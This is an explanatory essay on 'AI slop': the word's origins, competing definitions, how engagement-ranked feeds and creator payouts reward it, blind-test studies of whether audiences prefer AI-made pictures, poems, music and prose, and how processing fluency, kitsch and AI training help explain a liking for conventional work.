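# Do audiences accept low-quality AI-generated content, and does it lower their taste?

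## What are "AI slop" and "taste", and how can either be measured?

AI slop is a disparaging name for content that people consider low in quality and effort and that was made with generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request). Its makers usually produce it in bulk, and much of it reaches people through social media feeds. Critics worry that people accept it, and some also worry that regular exposure to it will lower audiences' taste. Evidence that audiences accept slop does little to show that it lowers their taste.

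In one well-known example, a TikTok account posted a video on 27 July 2025 that seemed to be night footage from a home security camera, showing several rabbits bouncing on a garden trampoline. Lead Stories' fact check *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025) reported that the clip drew more than 57 million views in a day, although one rabbit vanishes partway through and another changes shape. 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok* put the count at 183 million and classed the clip as slop, but also called it "extremely adorable". The view count alone doesn't show how many viewers thought the video was good, or how many would have watched it had they known it was AI-generated.

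### The word

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). It became internet slang well before generative AI. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched archives of the message board 4chan and found the word from February 2010 onwards. During the 2010s, users there applied it to films and other entertainment they considered lazy and interchangeable. Read, in *What is "slop," exactly?*, points instead to "goyslop", an antisemitic joke that 4chan users coined in 2016 for cheap processed food. Language Log's *Origins of slop* cites a Wiktionary entry that treats the slang as a possible shortening of that word. This origin is doubtful because the 2010 posts predate the joke, though the joke may well have helped the word spread.

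The AI sense of "slop" emerged after the first popular image generators appeared in 2022, and for about two years only a small circle used it. In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison took up the term from a tweet and helped spread it. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, compared it with "spam", the name for unwanted email, and gave the example of a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. When a New York Times reporter asked the linguist Adam Aleksic about the word that June, he had never heard it in this sense. In *the linguistic observer effect*, Aleksic recalls finding only a few thousand search hits, from 4chan users and technology workers. The Times article, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), left open whether the word would catch on.

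Cambridge Dictionary added a new sense of "slop" in June 2025, defining it as internet content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Bookseller's *Cambridge Dictionary adds new definition for slop*. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year that December, and the American Dialect Society did the same in January 2026. The society's 2024 nominee had been the phrase "AI slop". A year later, according to the society's *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, the noun could stand alone because people assumed the AI part.

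Cambridge's definition of slop includes content made by humans, while Merriam-Webster's requires that it be made by AI and, usually, in quantity. Neither definition depends on whether the audience wanted the content, which was Willison's whole point.

### Three ways to draw the line

One approach is to look for slop in the work itself. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and sorted their answers into three categories. Information utility covers density (how much substance the text has for its length) and relevance to the task. Information quality covers factual accuracy and bias. Style covers repetitive or template-like structure, poor coherence, and faults of tone such as wordiness or needlessly complex vocabulary.

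The team then hired professional copy-editors to apply the scheme to news articles and to short answers to search queries. In the main round, three editors each decided whether a text was slop overall and then marked the offending passages. They agreed fairly well on which passages to mark, with between 64% and 80% of one editor's passages overlapping with another's. They barely agreed on the overall verdict. Cohen's kappa, a statistic on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can understate agreement when one verdict is rarer than the other (the editors called about 36% of articles slop), but a statistic that corrects for this reached only 0.21 at best. Agreement was better on news alone.

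Texts with more marked passages were judged to be slop more often, with a correlation of 0.63. This may be partly because editors gave their verdict first, and an editor who has just called an article slop will probably look harder for its faults. Irrelevance was the strongest single predictor of the verdict. The markers also appear in human writing, including a news article that Shaib and colleagues print with several of them highlighted. So the scheme is decent for describing what is wrong with a text but poor for deciding whether it is slop.

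A second approach is to examine how content is produced and circulated. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will find a sharp boundary around slop, so they define it by family resemblance, with three typical features: "superficial competence" (a polish that would take real skill without AI, with little substance beneath it), "asymmetric effort" (far less work than the same output would otherwise need) and mass producibility. The first is still a judgement about the work. The other two concern production, and researchers can check some of that from outside, though not how long somebody spent on any one video. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined 153 social media accounts and identified a type that specialises in automated production and posting of AI content. Such accounts had posted over 80% of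 the AI imagery that the team found in TikTok search results.

The third approach lets the audience decide what counts as slop. Willison later defined slop, in *41 posts tagged "slop"*, as "both unrequested and unreviewed", and whether content is unrequested depends entirely on who receives it. Li and Banks, drawing on Reddit discussions, likewise include disagreement among audiences in their definition. 404 Media's *AI Slop* page reported in July 2026 that LinkedIn had given users a "Seems Like AI Slop" button.

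*Fruit Love Island* shows how much the approaches can differ. This AI-generated parody of the dating programme *Love Island*, with talking fruit as contestants, began on TikTok and YouTube in March 2026. Its 22 episodes drew more than 300 million views, according to C21Media's *Fruit Love Island takes social media by storm*.

The series looks like slop when judged by its features. A reviewer quoted in The Standard's *AI generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm* pointed out a character with one pink arm and one green, and The Decoder's *AI-generated dating show pulls 10 million views per episode on TikTok* noted that lips didn't match the speech. Whether its production makes it slop depends on how slop is defined. The anonymous creator claimed to spend hours on each video, writing scripts and redoing scenes whenever the software failed, which is hardly "unreviewed". But 21 episodes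 were out by the week after the launch, a pace that would normally take a studio, so the effort is still asymmetric in Kommers and colleagues' sense. As for the audience, viewers voted on the plot and set up fan accounts, while online commentators called the series "the perfect example of AI slop" and platforms reportedly began removing episodes as low-quality content.

Whether people accept slop depends heavily on how it is defined. If slop means content that nobody wanted, people reject it by definition, but if it means anything a machine produces cheaply and in bulk, they might love it. An experiment that compares AI pictures with human ones tests machine authorship, which differs from both definitions because some of the AI pictures may be good.

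### Five things a study might measure

Researchers who say that people "like" or "accept" a piece of AI content may have measured any of several things. Suppose a forty-second AI-generated clip shows an old fisherman wading into a storm to save a puppy, over swelling piano music. The clip and all the scores below are invented.

| Measure | How a study obtains it | The puppy clip |
|---|---|---|
| Technical finish | Count visible faults, such as extra fingers or warped objects | 9 out of 10 |
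| Enjoyment | Ask viewers how much they liked watching it | 7 out of 10 |
| Perceived quality | Ask the same viewers how good it is | 4 out of 10 |
| Expert judgement | Ask film editors or critics to rate it | 2 out of 10 |
| Engagement | Read the platform's records of viewing, likes, comments and shares | Average viewing time 36 of 40 seconds |

A company could accurately report the last row and call the clip a hit, while a critic could accurately cite the fourth row and call it junk.

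These distinctions also appear among real viewers. A nursing student quoted in The Crimson White's *UA students react to TikTok's Fruit Love Island* enjoyed the series but was embarrassed by it, saying, "I'm ashamed to admit I love it." Ludmila Lupinacci, a lecturer in digital media at the University of Leeds, suggested to the news agency AFP that the series' visual glitches may be part of its appeal, in which case poor finish could increase enjoyment. Lupinacci also mentioned hate-watching, or watching in order to mock, which registers as engagement like any other viewing.

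None of the five alone establishes a preference, which a person can show only by choosing between at least two things. Someone who watches the puppy clip because it came up next, and would have watched something else just as readily, is showing tolerance, which means continuing to consume something without preferring it. Viewing records from a feed mix preference and tolerance because of how the feed picks its items.

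### How a feed chooses, and how creators get paid

An engagement-optimised feed starts with a pool of posts that it could show a particular user. For each post, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to like or share it, and how long they will watch. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total at the top. It then records what the user does and uses that data to make later estimates.

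Suppose a company ranks videos by a score that gives a like a weight of 1, a share a weight of 5 and each second of viewing a weight of 0.1. For one user, the model predicts a 4% chance of a like for the puppy clip, a 1% chance of a share and 36 seconds of viewing, so the clip scores 0.04 + 0.05 + 3.6, or 3.69. A short documentary about lifeboat crews is twice as likely to get a like and twice as likely to get a share, but its expected viewing time is only 15 seconds. It scores 0.08 + 0.10 + 1.5, or 1.68, so the puppy clip ranks higher. The weights are invented and real systems use many more signals, but this score doesn't measure whether the user would call either video good.

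The loop also responds quickly to small signs of interest. In *I Was Scrolling and Then I Saw a Pregnant Strawberry* (2026), Piera Riccio, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, recounts that she watched one AI fruit drama on Instagram while bored, and the app began recommending more and more of them. Users can try to reduce such recommendations with a "Not interested" button, but Li and Banks cite research in which such tactics often seemed ineffective.

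Several platforms share revenue with creators or pay them bonuses. Li and Banks describe TikTok's Creator Rewards Program as tied mainly to virality, with a threshold of 100,000 views in the past 30 days as of August 2026. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents per thousand views, a clip with 20,000 views would earn $10. An animator who spent two days making it would lose money, while someone who spent 50 cents on a prompt would make $9.50 and could post another clip in an hour.

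### Taste, and what its decline would look like

Taste here means a person's lasting ability to tell better work from worse and tendency to prefer the better. These don't always go together, since many people can tell which of two films is better and still watch the worse one after a long day.

A test of taste therefore needs two scores, one for the ability to recognize better work and one for the willingness to choose it. Researchers could measure ability by showing people pairs of works in which one is better by some independent standard, such as blind ratings from an expert panel, and counting how often each person identifies the better one. They could measure willingness by letting people pick one work from each pair to watch, with both equally easy to get, and counting how often they choose the better one. "Degradation" is testable if it is defined as a fall in either score, in the same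 person over time or between successive groups of similar people. To attribute a fall to slop, researchers would also need a comparison group that saw less of it, ideally with people assigned to groups at random.

Much of what people offer as evidence of declining taste doesn't show that anyone's taste has declined. If a feed fills up with worse videos, its users will watch worse videos even if their taste hasn't changed. The average choice on a platform can also change because it attracts new users, without any individual changing.

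Standards of taste can also change. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch (competent, conventional work that draws easy emotions), and his examples included Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures. Kommers and colleagues point out that those songs are now part of the "Great American Songbook" and that Rockwell has his own museum. A decline by Greenberg's standard might be an improvement by a later one, so a study has to choose its standard at the start and keep to it. Kommers and colleagues leave the question of how slop will change the kind of content people want to future research.

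If somebody did find a fall, the next thing to ask would be how big it was. Psychologists often answer with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose group A spends six months with an ordinary mix of videos and group B with a feed full of slop. Afterwards, group A identifies the better work in an average of 70 pairs out of 100 and group B in 67, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The difference of 3 divided by the standard deviation of 10 gives a d of 0.3. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect would be fairly small. If the scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen member of A would score higher than a randomly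 chosen member of B about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Because d has no units, it allows rough comparison between a study that used a ten-point scale and one that counted correct answers. But the studies may still measure different things, and a d of 0.3 for enjoyment is not evidence about taste.

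## Do people prefer machine-made work when they do not know who made it?

In tests since 2024 where untrained audiences judged works without knowing who or what made them, they usually liked AI work about as much as human work, and sometimes more. Trained readers have liked AI work less, at least when the AI worked from an ordinary prompt. But the people who run these tests also choose the works, and a carefully chosen AI picture may be very different from the slop in an ordinary feed.

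Failing to identify AI work is also different from preferring it. Someone could prefer the human picture in every pair without being able to tell which pictures a machine made.

### Pictures

In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed readers 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and asked which were which. The median score among the 11,123 participants was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing (Alexander, *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, 2024). People relied heavily on style, and most took the AI-generated Impressionist pictures for human work and the only human-made one, a village scene by Gauguin, for AI.

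Alexander also asked people to name a favourite. The two most popular pictures were AI-generated, as were six of the top ten, but AI's overall lead was narrow. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the responses and found that AI pictures made up 56% of favourites, compared with 52% of the other pictures that the same people had judged. The most popular picture, an AI café scene, was the favourite of 642 people, or about 7%. AI pictures also outnumbered human ones among the Impressionist works, and if Impressionist works are excluded, the top two pictures are by human artists.

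Grassini and Koivisto (2024) found a similar tendency in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, a study with 201 people and 40 images, half of them AI-generated. Participants couldn't reliably tell which were which, and they liked the AI images more than the human-made ones the researchers selected.

### Poems

The best-known result on poetry comes from Porter and Machery (2024), who used ChatGPT-3.5, an early model, to imitate famous poets for *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. In the first experiment, according to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet. They correctly identified whether a poem was human or AI-generated 46.6% of the time, which is lower than the 50% expected from guessing. Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*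 that readers could to some extent tell the two kinds of poem apart but mistook the AI poems for the human ones and vice versa.

In a second experiment, new participants rated ten poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. The human poets were Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky. Chen and colleagues calculated from the published data that, among the 230 people who were told nothing about authorship, the AI poems averaged 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems 4.18. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the AI poems in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

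Readers in 2026 were no better at spotting AI poems. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates read poems by established poets and by a language model that had been through a poetry workshop. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 judges who knew English poetry correctly identified 45% of AI poems and 42.5% of human ones. Both results concern recognition, so the main evidence on which poems people prefer still comes from tests of a model now several generations old.

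### Music

A widely quoted statistic is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. It comes from an October 2025 survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer. Participants heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated, according to Deezer's press release (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock songs and that the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

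The scoring makes the result look more dramatic than it is. Participants passed only if they got all three tracks right, so somebody who got two right counted as unable to tell the difference. Random guessing would produce a pass rate of 12.5%, but only 3% of participants passed, so guessing can't fully explain the result. Perhaps many of them misjudged the same track, much as Porter and Machery's readers did with poems. Deezer didn't publish track-by-track figures in the release, so readers can't check this or work out how often people recognised an AI song. The test also didn't measure which song participants liked best.

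Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more carefully controlled test. They paired songs by independent human artists with songs that users of the AI music generator Suno had shared on Reddit. The 308 listeners in the analysis could say that one song was AI-generated, that both or neither were, or that they couldn't tell. When they picked one song, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, no better than chance, and 66% of the time if the two songs sounded very similar.

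Similar pairs were probably easier because differences in genre no longer distracted listeners from the signs of AI. Listeners who focused on the vocals or on technical aspects were more often right, and for similar pairs with lyrics the success rate rose to 75%. People who had played an instrument for over ten years and people who already knew about AI music services also did better. But someone who hears an AI song on a playlist has no similar human song to compare it with.

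In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) asked more than 2,500 people which ten-second clips they preferred. The clips came from 12 AI systems and from the collection of independent artists' music that Figueiredo's team also used. Clips from the mid-2024 versions of Suno and its rival Udio ranked above the human tracks. However, every clip was instrumental, so listeners couldn't use the vocal cues that helped in the other experiment. The researchers also cut longer tracks down to their most energetic ten seconds, and a song that sounds good for that long may still be dull after two minutes.

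### Favourites and beliefs about who made them

People in a blind test still guess whether a person or a machine made a work, and their guesses are correlated with what they like. Chen and colleagues looked at the 9,152 people in Alexander's test who named a favourite picture and judged whether it was human-made. These participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time.

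Some people call more pictures human than others do, and some pictures look more human to everybody. To allow for both, the team used this model:

$$\text{JudgedHuman}_{ij} = \beta\,\text{Favourite}_{ij} + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *i* is a person and *j* a picture. The left side is 1 if the person judged the picture to be human-made and 0 otherwise, and Favourite is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite. The term α reflects how readily the person says "human", γ reflects how human the picture looks to people in general, and ε is the error term. The coefficient β is the extra chance of a "human" verdict when the picture is the person's favourite. It was 22.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.3 to 22.9).

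The estimate was positive for all 50 pictures. It was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so the pattern can't come only from art lovers who recognise real paintings. The pattern was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before. Style explains little of it, because the estimate was still about 19 or 20 points when each favourite was compared only with pictures that tend to get similar verdicts. Hardly anyone thought the AI picture *Ancient Gate* was human-made, but 22% of its fans did, compared with 9% of everyone else.

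Respondents also rated AI art in general, on artistic grounds, from 1 to 5. Among the most negative, 47% had an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% among the most positive. Choosing at random would have given 52%, so both groups leaned slightly in the direction of their opinions.

The groups differed more in who they thought had made their favourite. Among people whose favourite was AI-made, 80% of those most negative about AI art thought a person had made it, compared with 56% of the most positive. This was partly because the most negative people chose AI pictures that others also mistook for human work. Their average score on the whole test was slightly higher than that of the most positive (63.9% against 60.3%). Of all the people most negative about AI art, 37% had an AI-made favourite that they thought a person had made.

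The link between liking a picture and believing that a person made it has several possible explanations. People may enjoy a picture more when they suspect that a person made it, which would explain why the link was strongest among people who dislike AI art (24.8 points) and weakest among its admirers (16.6). People may also treat their enjoyment as evidence that a person made the picture. This would explain why the link persists among admirers of AI art, and some respondents reasoned this way, writing for example that a picture "seems to have artistic vision". Something else, such as a sense that the artist meant something, might raise both liking and belief. Or people may want their answers to be consistent.

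In Alexander's test, people named a favourite after judging whether each picture was made by a human or AI, so they might have chosen only from those they thought were human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore used Porter and Machery's poetry data, where readers rated each poem before guessing its author. For both AI and human poems, each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance that the reader would guess a human wrote it. But asking for the rating first doesn't rule out the same problem, because a reader may suspect a machine while reading and rate the poem accordingly.

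Neither dataset can distinguish between the explanations, because no one changed how much people enjoyed a work while keeping the work the same. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment based on older research into mood. People would look at pictures while pleasant music plays, and the experimenter would tell half of them that the music may be lifting their mood. If people treat pleasure as evidence of a human artist, the link between enjoying a picture and believing a human made it should weaken in that half, but if belief drives enjoyment instead, the link should change little.

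People who prefer an AI picture in a blind test often think a human made it. The same happened with music in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025). Of the 34 listeners who preferred an AI-generated calm track and judged who had composed it, 32 thought a person had. So a blind test can show that people enjoy an AI work, but not that they would accept it if they knew AI had made it.

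### Trained and untrained readers

In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, one in each pair by a published author, such as Cormac McCarthy or Ursula K. Le Guin, and the other by an AI. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% said they preferred the AI writing, according to SmarterX. But the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the newspaper had asked the AI model Claude to pick a strong piece of human writing and then write its own version. The blogger thought some of the human samples Claude picked weren't especially good.

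In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a more careful experiment that tested trained and untrained readers on the same texts. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Marilynne Robinson and Han Kang. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

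The 28 writers then compared human and AI versions in pairs, never judging their own work, and so did 516 college-educated readers whom the team recruited online. These are the shares of comparisons in which they chose the AI version as better written:

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a prompt only | about 27% | about 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

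The figures in the first row are converted from the odds ratios the team reported, 0.13 and 1.82. Those ratios divide the odds that readers choose the AI version by the odds that they choose the human one, which makes a majority look bigger than it is. For example, the 70% in the table corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.42.

With prompting alone, lay judges and trained readers disagreed about the same passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave, using a smaller group of 131 lay judges. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One rejected a passage because it was "hard to grasp at first, had to reread", while a trained reader preferred it for its distinctive narrative voice. Another lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for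 long sentences.

Trained readers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. Their kappa score, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 for the quality of the prompted passages, compared with 0.08 for general readers. This suggests that the trained readers shared a standard, which may partly come from the similar programmes nearly all of them had been through.

Still, fine-tuning reversed the writers' verdict, so they weren't simply favoring human work. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed habits such as heavy use of clichés, and that the AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The reversal unsettled some of the writers. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told them what they had chosen, one admitted looking "primarily for just readability".

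Being an expert in a field doesn't guarantee skill at spotting AI work. Professional artists averaged 66% in Alexander's test, only six points above everyone else. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

The models in the prose experiment are now old, but readers don't consistently prefer the work of newer ones. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) describes an AI system that writes scripts for short dramas using a library of learned writing skills. Five readers compared its scripts with human originals, and preferred the human version 47 times and the AI version 21 times, with seven ties. The professional screenwriter among them chose the AI version in 9 of 15 pairs, while the other four chose it in only 12 of 60. With only one screenwriter, this difference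 may just be personal taste.

People don't always prefer stories written by a stronger model. In one extreme case from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), most human readers preferred a story by GPT-4o to one by its successor, GPT-5, although they found GPT-5's more engaging and complex. GPT-5's story had lines like "Memories don't keep time, they keep texture." All five AI judges preferred GPT-5's story on every measure.

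The newest models can also identify AI prose as accurately as specialised detectors when given only a simple prompt, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). So even when ordinary readers are guessing, AI and human writing often still differ in ways a better reader can detect.

### Do people prefer mediocre work?

These findings would show that people prefer mediocre work only if the AI works were mediocre, the human works were better, and people judged them much as they do at home.

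Alexander's pictures don't meet the first condition. The AI ones came from people who make AI art, and he threw out submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands. He also avoided most pictures in the glossy "house style" of the image generator DALL-E, because everyone already recognised it. He left out human pictures with features that AI handled badly at the time, such as complicated wrestling poses. This was a sensible way to test whether people could detect subtle differences, but it removed much of what people mean by slop. As he says, people who loathe AI art may be sick of bad examples in one style, in which case enjoying his selection doesn't contradict their dislike.

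The choice of human works matters just as much. The human passages in the prose experiment were imitations by early-career writers, and the team left out the original authors' versions because readers might have recognised them. Readers who preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson to a student's might still have preferred her own writing to both. The music clips came from independent artists rather than from hits.

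Readers may give some human poems low marks because the poems are hard to understand. Chaucer wrote in fourteenth-century English, and a reader who marks him down after one reading may not have understood him. Preferring a clearer poem doesn't show that the reader prefers bad poetry. A better experiment would include human poems that critics admire and that anyone can follow. If people still preferred ChatGPT's imitations to those, that would be much stronger evidence of bad taste.

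Most of these tests were also quick, and some faults take time to notice. Alexander showed *Ancient Gate*, which he especially liked, to a digital artist who goes by Ilzo. She called it "superficially detailed, but all the details are bad and incoherent", and pointed to ornaments that don't resemble anything and arches that trail off halfway. More generally, she said AI art looks good to non-artists until they inspect it closely. A single test also can't show the effect of repetition. Someone who enjoys one AI picture among 50 varied ones may well be tired of the style after seeing a hundred like it in a feed.

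People also didn't have to buy the picture they chose or spend an evening reading the rest of the novel. Picking a favourite among 50 pictures shows a real preference, but that preference may be too weak to make anyone look for more of the same.

The best evidence that people prefer worse work comes from the prompted half of the prose experiment. Trained readers rejected the AI passages about 73% of the time, while general readers chose the same passages about 57% of the time. If the trained readers' judgement is the standard, the general readers leaned towards the worse writing. But the lean was slight, and the general readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better, so many of them may have had no strong preference.

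## Why does conventional, easy work please so many people?

People tend to like what they can take in easily, and conventional work is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Although easy work can also be dull, fluency may be why general readers in the prose experiment praised writing that flowed, and why Porter and Machery's readers preferred the more accessible poems.

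### From ease to liking

*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) explains why people find things more attractive when they are easy to process. Some things are easier to process than others because they are clear, symmetrical or typical of their kind, or because the viewer has met them before. Easy processing feels mildly good, and the viewer takes this feeling for a reaction to the object. The effect is strongest when the ease is unexpected, and it disappears if the viewer attributes the good feeling to something else.

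The evidence comes largely from experiments that make a picture easier to recognise without changing it. In one, Reber and colleagues showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, they flashed an outline of the same object or a different one, too briefly for anyone to notice. People recognised the picture faster and liked it more after a matching outline. Another team recorded facial muscle activity and found that easy pictures activated the smiling muscle within three seconds, before people rated them.

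A further experiment tested the third and fourth steps. The researchers played strange background music and told some participants that it might affect their feelings about the pictures. Those participants no longer preferred the easier pictures. Others were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and they kept their preference. So people seem to judge the pictures by the good feeling that ease produces.

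People also tend to prefer typical paintings, furniture, dogs and watches to unusual ones, and listeners gave high ratings to a musical performance that a researcher made by averaging several performers' versions.

People without musical training prefer typical chord progressions, but experts don't. Reber and colleagues suggest that training makes complex work easier to process. They also suggest that experts consider the ideas behind a work, and may mark down a simple one even when it pleases them. Either explanation could account for why trained and general readers disagreed about the same AI prose, although that experiment didn't measure how easily readers processed it.

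Most of this research concerns mild reactions to simple things, and some of the effects are brief. Strong contrast made circles more attractive when people saw them for a second or less, but made no difference at ten seconds. A short story takes minutes to read, so if fluency matters there, the kind that matters is probably how easily readers grasp the meaning. Reber and colleagues think ease of understanding affects liking in the same way as ease of seeing.

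### Why easy work can also bore

People want more than ease, since they prefer a song to a single note, which is easier to take in. Graf and Landwehr (2015), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, therefore divide liking into two stages.

The first stage is automatic. People feel pleasure if a work is easier to take in than they expected, and displeasure if it is harder. Many stop there. They are more likely to continue if the work was hard, or if they are in the mood to learn something from it. In the second stage, they think about the work. They become interested if it gets easier as they think, confused if it stays hard, and bored if there was never anything to work out.

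The same easy picture can please someone who glances at it and bore someone who wants to think about it. The artist Ilzo's complaint about *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture with meaningless ornaments, is closer to confusion than boredom, because the picture's details made no more sense when she looked harder.

*Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (2017) tested the model with 424 Americans and nine abstract pictures, which earlier participants had rated as easy, medium or hard to process. Some people gave a gut reaction, while others first thought up a title for each picture. People got more pleasure from pictures that were easier to process. Interest depended on effort, and hard pictures became interesting when they grew easier as people thought about them. In a second experiment, people found typical chairs and lamps more attractive mainly because they were more pleasant, but unusual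 designs could become more attractive by being interesting if people thought about them first.

Most blind tests of AI work resemble the gut-reaction condition, which probably favours whatever is easiest to take in.

### What makes something kitsch

Kulka's *Kitsch and Art* (1996) gives three criteria for kitsch: it depicts something emotionally charged, the audience can identify the subject instantly, and the work doesn't substantially enrich the audience's associations with that subject. The invented clip of a fisherman saving a puppy easily meets the first two. It also meets the third, unless viewers come away with a new thought about courage, the sea or dogs.

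Kitsch has to be competently made. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, note that a toddler's copy of the Mona Lisa would fail as kitsch because nobody would recognise it. Kitsch also has to be conventional. Someone making it in 1900 wouldn't have invented cubism, because that would have confused customers. *Kitch and Art* (2011) therefore treats kitsch as a separate category and denies that it is on a continuum with bad or mediocre art.

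Audiences enjoy conventional, easy work partly because they enjoy their own feelings about it. The novelist Milan Kundera described two tears, one shed at the sight of children running on the grass and the other at how nice it is to be moved by them along with everybody else. Schmalzried (2024) argues in *The Antinomy of Kitsch* that the main function of kitsch is to provide this self-enjoyment. She rejects the idea that kitsch must deceive people into thinking it is art, since people who call a series their guilty pleasure know what they are watching.

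### How training could produce kitsch

Klinge and colleagues argue that the way developers train AI almost inevitably produces kitsch. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. This rewards common continuations, and so favours familiar phrasing and widely shared emotions. Developers then train the model to win human approval, using a second model that has learned from people's ratings to predict how well an answer would score. Klinge and colleagues call this "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal".

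The prediction half of this argument is incomplete, because a perfect predictor would write unusual sentences as often as people do. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, from before and after the later stages of training. They generated 16 stories for each prompt. The early model's 16 stories were about as varied in meaning as 6.9 completely different ones, and the finished models' stories were about as varied as 2.6, even though their wording had become more varied. Much of the sameness therefore appeared after the model had learned to predict text.

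An AI judge nevertheless preferred the finished models' stories to the early model's more than 97% of the time. Some of that preference surely reflects real improvement, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which an AI judge of creative writing favoured typical AI style over human unpredictability.

The approval half has better support. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had found equally correct, and checked which answer in each pair the raters had called more helpful. The raters leaned towards the one that an untuned model found more predictable. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to processing fluency and related habits of mind, and describe it with a simple model:

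$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is the rating, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the untuned model would give that answer, and ε is noise. The number α measures how much raters favour typical answers, with zero meaning no preference. The team estimated it at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model they used.

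Tuning pushes the model towards high ratings, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to where it started. If several answers are equally good, the tuned model's probabilities become

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose an untuned model has three equally good openings for a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, tuning cubes these shares and rescales them to total 100%, giving about 78%, 17% and 5%. A modest preference among raters has made the most typical opening dominant. In one of the team's examples, a model wrote three stories about a bear, and all three began with an old bear ambling through a forest it had walked for fifteen or twenty years.

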